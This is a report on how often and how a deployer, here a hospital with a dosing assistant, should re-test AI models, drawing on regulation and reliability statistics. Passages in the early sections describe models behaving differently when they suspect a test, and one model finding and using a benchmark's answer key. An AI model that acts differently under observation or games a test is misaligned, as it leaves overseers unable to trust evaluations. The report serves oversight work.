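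Other evidence is consistent with this but harder to interpret. In *SayDo*'s (2026) tests of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The dangers may have been more obvious in the episodes where it suspected a test. In one of those episodes, the model noted that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and did so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) similarly warns that a model may behave worse in a test because it infers that nothing real is at stake.

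The effect is far from universal. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models, of which 24 could tell tests from real use better than chance. Changing the framing of harmful requests made a significant difference in 21 of 140 comparisons, though in the worst case compliance rose by 30 points. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. A gap of one percentage point is still as large as the hospital's entire limit.

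Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like real use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer claims a rate below 10% in deployment. If the differential is −20 points, the true rate in deployment is 25% and the claim is false, although the test appeared to support it. More test runs of the same kind would not reveal the error. Mixing the two conditions and reporting a single score would also hide the difference. In an equal mix, a model that always misbehaves in one condition and never in the other scores 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

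The best available remedy is to make tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes de-identified conversations from a recent deployment, keeps the opening fixed and has the new model continue from there. Models showed signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic, while the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. This shows that the simulated tests were harder to recognise, but a model can still behave differently in them than in real use for other reasons.

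The hospital's sample of real messages already does much of this. Staff should keep the spelling mistakes and abbreviations, and give the fictional patients varied birthdays. But old messages contain few rare emergencies, and patients may ask different things once they know that software is answering.

After launch, the hospital can compare its test result with a random sample of live replies, graded by the same rules. It would need roughly 1,200 graded replies from the test and another 1,200 from live use to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.3% in the test to 1.3% in live use. Until the hospital has that evidence, a nurse should approve each live reply before the patient sees it.

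### Questions the model has already seen

Public test questions often end up in the text developers use to train models, even when nobody intends to cheat. A model that has seen a question with its answer may get it right without being able to handle a similar one. For example, it might have learned the safe reply to a well-known question about paracetamol but still make mistakes about less familiar medicines.

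A model can also find the answers during a test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred from unusually specific questions that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. It then found and used the answer key. Keeping the questions out of the training data would not have prevented this.

New questions are the obvious protection against a model having trained on the test. Kelly and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch and published only about 20% of them. The hospital's requests come from private messages, so they are unlikely to be in any training set before the first test. Once the hospital sends them to a hosted model, however, they are on the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from training on them, but the hospital would have difficulty checking whether it did.

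The hospital should therefore draw new requests for each full re-test. If results improve on the 100 fixed requests it sends every week but not on the new ones, the model may have learned those requests, or the developer may have corrected a few narrow problems. If the assistant can search the web, staff should also read its search log and replace any request for which it found the test's answers.

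## Setting the time between re-tests

A complete re-test measures how the hospital group's assistant behaved during the weeks of the test. The longer the group waits before the next one, the more likely it is that something has changed unnoticed. Governments have begun to set timetables for checks on developers, though many are voluntary or only proposed. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

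| Rule or proposal | Status | Regular timetable | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, published July 2025 | Updated report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Updated report before the release of a change that undermines the old one |
| California's SB 53, with similar frameworks in New York and Illinois | California's law took effect in January 2026 | In California, a yearly review of the developer's safety framework and a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | In California, a report with each new or substantially modified model |
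| US government testing before release | Voluntary | None | Up to 30 days' access before a new model comes out |
| White House accord with six companies | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 | None, though each company is to hire an outside auditor by December 31 | Internal monitoring during training and use |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Compliance audit every year; independent assessor's report at least every six months | Extra assessments on the government's order; assessor's report within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds |

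### Timetables in law and in proposals

The EU code has the most elaborate exceptions. A developer can skip a six-month update if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. A model that meets this last condition also does not need outside evaluators, which the code otherwise requires unless the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The exemption for similarly safe models is a little like reduced inspection in a factory, but it depends on a comparison between two models instead of a run of good results. The developer makes that comparison, so an outsider would want to know which earlier model it chose.

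California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law leaves it to developers to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check what they say. The law does not require an outside audit. The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

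The federal arrangements are voluntary and set no date for testing a model again. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine major new models before and after release. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

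A hospital can learn little from this testing. In September, policy advocates asked the White House to publish the framework behind the order (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), but The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The Commerce Department's centre, now called CAISSI, may also be less independent than it was. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to that office informally.

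The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies later agreed that each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

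The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. A deployer should find out what an auditor examined before relying on the audit to postpone its own test.

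### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would go further than any of these American arrangements. It sets duties by developer size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Every year, a large developer would have to hire a third party to audit whether it had followed its own published safety framework.

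A developer that followed a weak framework could pass that audit. The bill therefore adds a second check for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would need a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework, the monitoring and the safeguards were adequate. The assessor would decide how often to report based on the nature and severity of the risks and how fast they were changing, but would have to report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days after receiving a report to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough.

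The bill would also let the government order an extra assessment between the regular reports to reproduce a finding, to see whether a developer had fixed a problem, or to follow a significant change in risk. Later regulations would set the criteria for what counts as a substantial modification to a model. If the assessor decided that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this to the government and the developer.

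Even if the bill passed, the public might wait two years or more for the first report. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then have to license an assessor. Very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor, and the first report could follow six months after that.

The bill had made little progress by the autumn. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in late August that one member was still pushing for a committee to take it up in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September.

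### A threshold that current models may not reach

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high.

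This would not necessarily free Anthropic from the FRONTIER Act. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, and the yearly audit and the assessor's reports apply to the company. But only frontier models need a report when they are released, so Anthropic could release a Claude model below the threshold without one. It is uncertain how many models this would exempt, because the bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, and Anthropic may have counted differently.

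The threshold will probably cover fewer models over time, since developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. The bill lets regulators raise the threshold but not lower it, which seems backwards. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, so its rules could still cover models below the American threshold.

The hospital could not use any of these timetables to decide when to re-test its dosing claim. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that involve weapons, certain unsupervised acts by a model, or a model that escapes control. It would not cover an assistant that gave one patient a dangerous dose.

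### Matching the timetable to the pace of change

A six-month timetable suits some claims much better than others. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, six or seven new models would come out between half-yearly reports, while the company's procedure for approving a release might change very little.

Brundage and colleagues propose scheduling checks of each claim according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture, security and incident response in depth once or twice a year. A training run, release or incident would prompt a review at the time. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, such as a served model's behaviour, configuration and use. When setting the schedule, auditors would also consider how much a change could affect risk, how uncertain they were, and how much assurance the audit was meant to give.

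Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an audit's conclusion should lapse when its assumptions stop being true. The certificate would list the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the model, and the changes that would require a new review. Information security and aviation already have similar rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems change more often and more subtly than products in other regulated industries, and that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to matter. Auditors who reacted to every small update would waste much of their time.

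The hospital can apply the same idea to its register of claims. It already has inexpensive daily and weekly checks for changes in the served model. It should re-test the dosing claim when it moves to a new snapshot, and it could read the latest outside reviews of catastrophic risk once a year. This schedule doesn't settle how long the hospital can wait before re-testing the dosing claim if the snapshot stays the same and the checks find no change.

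### Calculating an interval

Suppose the hospital re-tests its dosing claim every *T* years and each test costs *c* dollars. Testing then costs *c*/*T* a year. Let λ be the average number of undisclosed changes a year that make the claim false, and let ℓ be the loss per year while such a change goes unnoticed. A change can come at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval and costs ℓ*T*/2. With λ such changes a year, the total yearly cost is

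C(T) = c/T + λℓT/2

More frequent testing raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/T² + λℓ/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (λℓ))

Warehouses use a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time, weighing the cost of placing orders against the cost of storage.

The hospital needs a rough figure for each input. If two pharmacists each review 473 replies at three minutes per reply, they work about 47 hours in total, which costs about $3,800 at $80 an hour. Choosing the messages, settling disagreements and writing up the result might bring the total, *c*, to $5,000.

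The hospital might assume a λ of 0.2, or one claim-breaking change every five years. Chauvin and colleagues monitored log probabilities and found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year, though their figure comes mostly from open-weight models. If just under a quarter of those changes broke the claim, 0.2 would be about right.

The loss, ℓ, is the hardest to estimate. At 2,000 risky requests a month, a change that raised the failure rate by one percentage point would produce 240 extra dangerous replies a year. If one in 60 of those led to harm costing $250,000, ℓ would be $1 million.

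With these figures, *T* is √(10,000 / 200,000), or 0.224 years (about 82 days). The table compares this with more convenient intervals.

| Time between tests | Testing, per year | Expected loss, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $60,000 | $8,330 | $68,330 |
| 82 days | $22,360 | $22,360 | $44,720 |
| Three months | $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Six months | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
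| One year | $5,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

Testing quarterly costs only about $280 a year more than testing at the ideal interval and is much easier to schedule. Testing yearly would more than double the total cost. Desai describes a certification for AI agents, AIUC-1, that also requires quarterly re-testing.

Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than the inputs do. If λ were 0.05 instead of 0.2, a quarter as large, *T* would only double, to 163 days. The hospital can therefore guess λ fairly badly without adding much to its total cost. If it assumed 0.05 when the true value was 0.2, it would test every 163 days and its total cost would be about $55,900, or 25% above the minimum. If it assumed 0.8 instead, it would test every 41 days, and the cost would again be 25% above the minimum.

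The formula also helps to value other safeguards. If the hospital's cheap checks caught three quarters of the claim-breaking changes within days, only the remaining quarter would count towards λ. The hospital could then test half as often, and its yearly cost would fall by about $22,000, not counting the cost of the checks. If a nurse had to approve replies and stopped 90% of the dangerous ones, ℓ would fall to $100,000 and *T* would rise to about 258 days. The nurse's time would cost far more than the hospital would save on tests, so the reason to have a nurse is to protect patients.

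### What the formula leaves out

**Irreversible harm.** The formula uses only averages, so it treats a 1% chance of a $100 million disaster as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. A hospital cannot treat a patient's death that way, so it should also work out how much harm could result if the assistant changed the day after a test. In the example, patients would receive about 54 extra dangerous replies before the next test 82 days later. If the hospital could accept no more than ten, it would have to test every 15 days, whatever interval the formula gave. Full tests at that rate would cost over $120,000 a year, so it would probably be better to have a nurse approve replies about medicines.

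**Imperfect tests.** The formula assumes that the first test after a change always reveals it. A change that affects only children's doses might get past a general test half the time. If each test catches a change with probability *d*, the average delay is no longer *T*/2 but *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

T = √(c / (λℓ(1/d − 1/2)))

With *d* at 0.5, this comes to 47 days. Adding more requests about children to the test might be better, since that makes each test more likely to catch the change.

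Tests also give false alarms. The 473-request plan fails an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% about 8% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm in four quarterly tests is about 29%. Each false alarm costs money to investigate, which is a reason for slightly longer intervals or larger tests.

After a failed test, the loss continues until somebody fixes the assistant or switches it off. A three-week delay would add about $11,500 a year to the expected loss in the example, however often the hospital tested. The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the assistant off.

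**An unknown rate of change.** The hospital can measure almost nothing about λ on its own. If changes come at random, a year without one shows only that λ is below about 3 per year, at 95% confidence. It would take 15 such years to show that λ is below 0.2, and no model stays in service that long. Hospitals that use the same model gain little by pooling their records, because one change at the developer would reach all of them at once. Pooling records from many different models would be more useful, but the average might not fit any particular developer.

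The rate is probably not constant either. Faults and hurried corrections seem more likely in the weeks around a major release or security incident than in a quiet month, but a formula with a single λ spaces tests evenly across both.

### Calendar or events

A hospital could instead test only after an event such as a new snapshot, a notice from the developer, an alarm from its own monitoring or a complaint from a patient. This focuses effort where the risk is highest and avoids unnecessary tests in quiet periods. But it works only if someone notices the event, and even Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the server faults of August and September 2025.

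Quarterly tests would have been a poor way to catch those faults too. The longest fault lasted 30 days, and a test every 82 days would have had about a 37% chance of falling within that period. Even then, the fault might not have affected enough of the test requests to show up. A weekly run of the 100 fixed requests would have fallen within that period at least four times. Scheduled full tests are better at catching lasting changes, such as a filter the developer has permanently loosened.

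A more obvious weakness of a fixed re-test schedule is that it can leave a new model untested for months. If the hospital tested on March 1 and switched to a new model on March 2, patients could use the untested model until the end of May.

The hospital should therefore run most tests in response to events and use the calendar to set the longest permitted gap, counted from the last full test. The European code and the FRONTIER Act are similar, with a six-month limit and earlier reports when something important changes.

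How often a hospital reaches the time limit for re-testing depends on how it handles new models. The three Fable releases between June and November 2026 were 84 and 69 days apart, so a hospital that tested and promptly adopted each one would never have reached a three-month limit. If it had stayed on the June snapshot, it would have had no new model to test and would have relied mainly on scheduled re-tests to catch changes that its cheap checks missed.

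Scheduled tests should not always fall on the same date, especially if the developer knows when to expect them. The hospital could instead test on a random day in each quarter. This would make the tests harder to anticipate, which is worth the small increase in the average time before a test catches a lasting change, from about 46 days to about 53.

The hospital's other claims need different limits. Resistance to hidden instructions can weaken even when the model stays the same, because attackers invent new methods, so λ has to include new attacks as well as changes to the system. If a specialist's test cost $20,000, one new attack a year succeeded, and a successful attack cost $200,000 for each year it went unnoticed, the formula would give an interval of 163 days, or roughly two tests a year. Between tests, staff could try newly published attacks themselves.

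The hospital cannot test the catastrophic-risk claim, so its closest substitute is reading outside reviews once a year. The best time to do this is a month or two before the supply contract comes up for renewal, while the hospital can still choose another developer.

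## Reducing tests as a track record grows

Quarterly tests of the dosing claim alone cost the hospital group about $20,000 a year. A factory would expect such a cost to fall as its supplier proved reliable. The hospital group might hope for the same, but whether its costs can fall depends on what it accepts as proof.

### What belongs in the record

A track record lists the developer's claims that someone outside the company has re-tested and whether each one held. A release that caused no known incident does not count. Suppose the hospital thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and a false claim would have a 10% chance of being discovered within a year. A year without such a discovery raises the probability that the claim is true only to about 82%. Passing a re-test that accepts all true claims and catches 95% of false ones raises it to about 99%. If nobody could have noticed that the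 claim was false, a year without a discovery adds no evidence. For example, outsiders would have seen almost a year of service with no apparent problems before Anthropic disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters.

The re-test also has to be able to show that the claim is false. Passing a test of 30 requests is weak evidence for a claimed failure rate of "under 1%", because a model with a 3% failure rate would pass 40% of the time. A pass by the hospital's own assistant counts towards the developer's record only if the hospital's set-up was similar enough to the developer's that a failure would have counted against the developer.

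The hospital should keep a separate record for each kind of claim. A company can be reliable at measuring refusals, which is mostly counting, but poor at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which also takes judgement. Claims of inability also become harder to sustain as models improve. Ten true claims that weak models could not help to build a weapon are little reason to believe the same claim about a much stronger model.

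Any track record will over-represent claims that are easy to check. Chaudhury found that only about a fifth of developers' claims could be directly verified, and a perfect score on those claims does not show that the rest are true.

### Twenty claims out of twenty

Let *q* be the share of the developer's claims that are true. A simple way to start is with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* re-tests in which every claim held, the probability that the next claim holds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The 95% lower bound, the value that *q* exceeds with 95% probability, is

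L = 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

If 20 out of 20 claims held, the next one has a 21/22 (about 95%) chance of holding, with a lower bound of 87%. If one of the 20 had failed, these figures would be 91% and 79%.

Some re-tests will be inconclusive. With 18 claims upheld and two results unclear, the lower bound is 85% if the hospital excludes the unclear results and 73% if it counts them as failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) handles a similar problem, uncertainty about which kinds of failure occurred, by using the lowest confidence that any of the possibilities allows. The hospital could likewise use 73% until it has repeated the two tests.

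The uniform prior is arbitrary, since few people would consider a developer's claims as likely to be nearly all false as nearly all true. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an alternative for safety-critical software. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst prediction consistent with them. Suppose the hospital will say only that there is an even chance that at least 95% of the developer's claims are true. Before any re-tests, the worst-case probability that the next claim holds is 47.5%. After 20 claims are re-tested and all hold, it is about 94%, close to the answer from the uniform prior.

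### Claims that stand or fall together

Both calculations assume that the 20 results are independent, which is much harder to defend than the choice of prior. Suppose the claims came from five releases, four from each. If the developer tested the wrong snapshot or used a faulty grading program for one release, all four claims from that release could be false. In the extreme case, where the claims from each release are either all true or all false, the hospital has five independent results instead of 20.

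| How the hospital counts 20 successes | Results they are worth | Chance that the next claim holds | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20 | 95% | 87% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within a release | 8 | 90% | 72% |
| Each release stands or falls together | 5 | 86% | 61% |

Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can have a large effect on conservative estimates. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a long enough run of successes can even lower the conservative confidence that software meets its failure limit, unless the software might be free of faults. This is plausibly because tests that kept repeating one another would also produce a very long run of successes.

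The hospital will rarely know the correlation, so it should count releases and treat the figure for 20 independent claims as the best case. It would need 20 clean releases to reach a lower bound of 87% this way.

### Pooling results

Hospitals could build a track record faster by sharing results. If ten hospitals re-test the same release, their combined results are more reliable and can cover more of the claims about it, but they still add only one release to the record.

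Combining different kinds of claim can hide how little evidence there is about some of them. If 18 of the 20 claims were about refusals and two about dangerous abilities, the record on dangerous abilities is two out of two, with a lower bound of 37%.

The case for pooling a developer's product lines is better, because a company probably tests all its models with the same staff and methods. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, fifteen pooled releases would take just under a year. But a flaw in those methods can cause the same mistake in several models, and models can share other faults too. In 2025 one wrong server setting corrupted the output of three Claude models. The hospital should probably count models as one release if they come out within a few weeks of one another and go through the same tests.

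Averaging across developers is the least useful. If four developers' claims always held and a fifth's held half the time, the pooled rate would be 90%, which greatly overstates the fifth's reliability. Other companies' results can still provide a starting point for a developer with no record. If 80% of re-tested claims across the industry had held, the hospital could start from 80%, weighted as five results. Five clean releases would then raise the estimate to 90%, compared with 86% from the uniform prior.

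### How long it takes to earn lighter testing

Under ISO's switching score, a supplier needs ten to fifteen accepted lots in a row to qualify for reduced inspection. The older American rules in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* require ten. The hospital could treat each release as a lot and accept it if every re-tested claim held. With four to six releases a year, a developer would then need roughly two to four years to qualify for reduced testing.

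A developer would replace several generations of models in that time, and even ten clean releases are not very strong evidence. A developer that makes a false claim in one release out of ten, on average, would still have a 35% chance of making none in ten releases.

### Existing schemes and ratings

No public scheme appears to reduce the testing of AI models because a developer's earlier claims held up when outsiders re-tested them. The nearest is the EU code's exemption from outside evaluation for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies it to each systemic risk separately, under three conditions:

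- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase it.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar safeguards, it has less to do for those models.

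Under this exemption, a developer with 20 confirmed claims gets the same treatment as a developer with none. The reference model may not have had a full assessment, because any model on the market before the code was published can qualify if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. But a clearly more capable flagship model would normally fail the condition on scores, so the exemption mostly saves work on models that add little new risk.

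Outsiders cannot tell whether the US government rewards a good record with fewer tests. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to give a nonprofit key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Commerce Department's testing centre has carried out more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. If the centre published which of the developers' claims its tests had confirmed, deployers could use those results to start a track record.

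Ratings of developers are easier to find, but they measure other things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July, from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which is the assumption a track record is supposed to test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They rated what companies had promised, and they point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing its test results.

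The two ratings also conflict. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. A deployer could use them to decide which developer to examine most closely at the start, but neither is a good reason to cut tests.

Outside testing often leaves no usable record. In a comparison of 2025 models, the Future of Life Institute listed nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, but OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in the model's system card. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers, and its own staff wrote the reports. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

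### A scheme with three levels

The hospital would therefore have to write its own rules. The scheme below assumes that the hospital tests eight claims. Two concern the greatest harms, which are dangerous dosing advice and failure to send patients with emergency symptoms for help. The other six cover ordinary matters, such as jargon and unnecessary refusals, and for these the hospital accepts a failure rate of up to 5%. A release is clean if outsiders re-tested the developer's claims and none failed.

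| | Full testing | Reduced testing | Light testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Every developer starts here | 5 clean releases in a row, with at least 20 claims re-tested | 15 clean releases in a row |
| Time to qualify at 4–6 releases a year | None | 10 to 15 months | 2½ to 4 years |
| Ordinary claims tested at each release | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Requests for each ordinary claim | 93 | 59 | 59 |
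| Longest gap between tests of ordinary claims if nothing changes | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Highest-harm claims | 473 requests each, at every release and at least every 3 months | The same | The same |
| Identity checks | Daily, weekly and before each re-test | The same | The same |
| Replies to grade at each release | 1,504 | 1,123 | 1,005 |

Each test of an ordinary claim allows one failure. An assistant exactly at the 5% limit passes about one time in 20 when the test uses 93 requests, and about one time in five when it uses 59. The hospital accepts the weaker test because a mistake about jargon does limited damage and the developer has a good record. Staff can choose which ordinary claims to test by putting the six in random order and testing them all before reshuffling, much like the rotational testing of medicines in Australia.

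Reduced testing saves only a quarter of the grading, and light testing saves a third, because most of the grading is for the two highest-harm claims. The hospital never cuts those tests, however good the developer's track record is, because the hospital's own prompt and record lookups can make the assistant give dangerous advice even if every figure in the developer's card is accurate. A deployer with a longer list of ordinary claims would save more.

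The first step is easier to reach than the factory rules would allow, so the cuts to testing at that stage have to be small. A developer that makes a false claim in one in five releases has a 33% chance of five clean releases in a row, but less than a 4% chance of fifteen. ISO describes lighter inspection as an incentive "at the discretion of the responsible authority". The hospital's patient-safety committee should have the same discretion. It could refuse to reduce testing if, for example, the re-tests had covered only the easiest claims.

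Any of these events returns the developer to full testing:

- A re-tested claim fails, and fails again on a new sample.
- An identity check reveals a change of model that the developer did not announce.
- The developer changes its test methods or stops publishing the figures that outsiders need for a re-test.
- A serious incident contradicts one of its claims, even one that the hospital had never tested.

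One failure is enough, as it is in the factory rules.

### The advantage for established developers

A scheme like this favours developers with many past releases. A newcomer starts at full testing even if its model is excellent. The hospital's pharmacists would spend about 50 more hours testing each of its releases than they would for a developer on light testing, which adds $4,000 at $80 an hour. The difference could be far larger for formal audits. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A small developer that paid for one at each of five releases a year would spend $1.5 million to $3 million a year before it earned any reduction.

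Secret rules would increase this advantage. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the White House framework are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

Some of the advantage is fair, because 15 clean releases are evidence that a newcomer does not have. Deployers can limit the rest by publishing their entry conditions, counting confirmed claims instead of sales or years in business, and accepting re-tests from before a developer had any customers. Developers of open-weight models may find it easier to build a record, since anyone can download and test the weights. Persuading someone to test an unknown company's model at all is harder. A hospital association could pay to re-test a newcomer's first few releases, which would cost its members little and might give them another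 supplier.

### Failures too rare to leave a record

A clean record provides very little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes this problem for robots. Engineers effectively collect only data without catastrophic failures, and these data make them more confident, so they need a conservative way to interpret them. Twenty releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a chance as high as 13% of one at each release. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 clean releases, or about 600 years at five releases a year.

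Aviation regulators have a partial answer. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an aircraft type that might make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime after only about 1,000 test flights. Nobody could show in advance that all those flights will be safe, so regulators need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Safe operation in that period supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months. The hospital could similarly start its assistant in one clinic, with a nurse approving every reply, and expand as the evidence grows.

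This approach works less well for AI than for aviation. The aviation argument relies on good evidence, gathered before the first passenger flight, that the software may have no faults, and developers have nothing comparable for a large AI model. Without such evidence, the uniform prior gives only about a 50% chance that *n* safe replies will be followed by another *n* safe replies, however large *n* is. Each new model also restarts much of the process. A small launch limits the damage only if the harm grows with use. A few hundred badly worded replies do less harm than a few million, but a model that helped one person make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe in its first week. For claims about harms of that size, a government or specialist assessor should fully test each new model that is more capable than the last.

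Assessors can also learn from near misses, which the European Commission defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If developers reported near misses and let outsiders check the reports, each developer would build a track record that includes some failures. Outside testers could send disguised dangerous requests and count how many the developer's monitoring catches, which would give them a failure rate without waiting for a real attack.

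## Deciding which claims a model change reopens

A good record reduces how much the hospital group tests at each release, but staff still have to decide which tests to repeat after a particular change. At the earlier estimates of $5,000 for a full dosing test and $20,000 for a specialist's attacks on the assistant, a hospital that changed something every month and ran both tests each time would spend $300,000 a year. If only three of the changes could affect dosing advice and two could affect resistance to hidden instructions, running just the relevant tests would cost $55,000, provided staff identified those changes correctly.

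### From a change to a list of claims

Staff can write down what changed and list the claims whose evidence depended on it, then re-test those claims and keep the rest, recording why.

The first step should cover more than the model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, lists new tasks, new users and newly discovered hazards among the changes that can void a claim about a deployed system. The hospital also has to record changes it did not make. If an identity check detects a change that nobody can explain, staff should treat the model as new until they learn otherwise.

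For the second step, staff need to know what each result depended on. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that one result can support a further claim only if the two match in the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or if separate evidence accounts for the differences. An update reopens only the claims whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. The hospital's dosing result depends on a particular snapshot, prompt, set of record lookups and filter, as well as on last year's messages and the pharmacists' definition of a dangerous reply. If the pharmacists tightened that definition, the claim would reopen even if the assistant had not changed.

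Some dependencies matter more than others, so *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes labelling each one in advance and combining the label with the size of the change.

| How much the result depends on the changed part | Smallest changes | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Re-test | Invalid |
| Partly | No effect | Review | Re-test |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

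"Review" means that a person confirms the result still holds. A result marked "re-test" can support the existing use until a stated deadline, but it cannot justify wider use. An invalid result leaves the claim unproven. If nobody recorded what a result depends on, it is marked "re-test" after any change above the smallest size, which gives staff a reason to keep the register complete.

Nobody has tested this scheme on real systems, and Srivastava calls the table's entries illustrative. The scheme also does not account for small changes adding up. If ten edits each raised the failure rate by 0.1 points, no practical test would detect any one of them, but together they would use up the hospital's whole 1% limit. Staff should therefore compare each new version with the last one they fully tested, not the one just before it, and run a full test after a fixed number of small edits.

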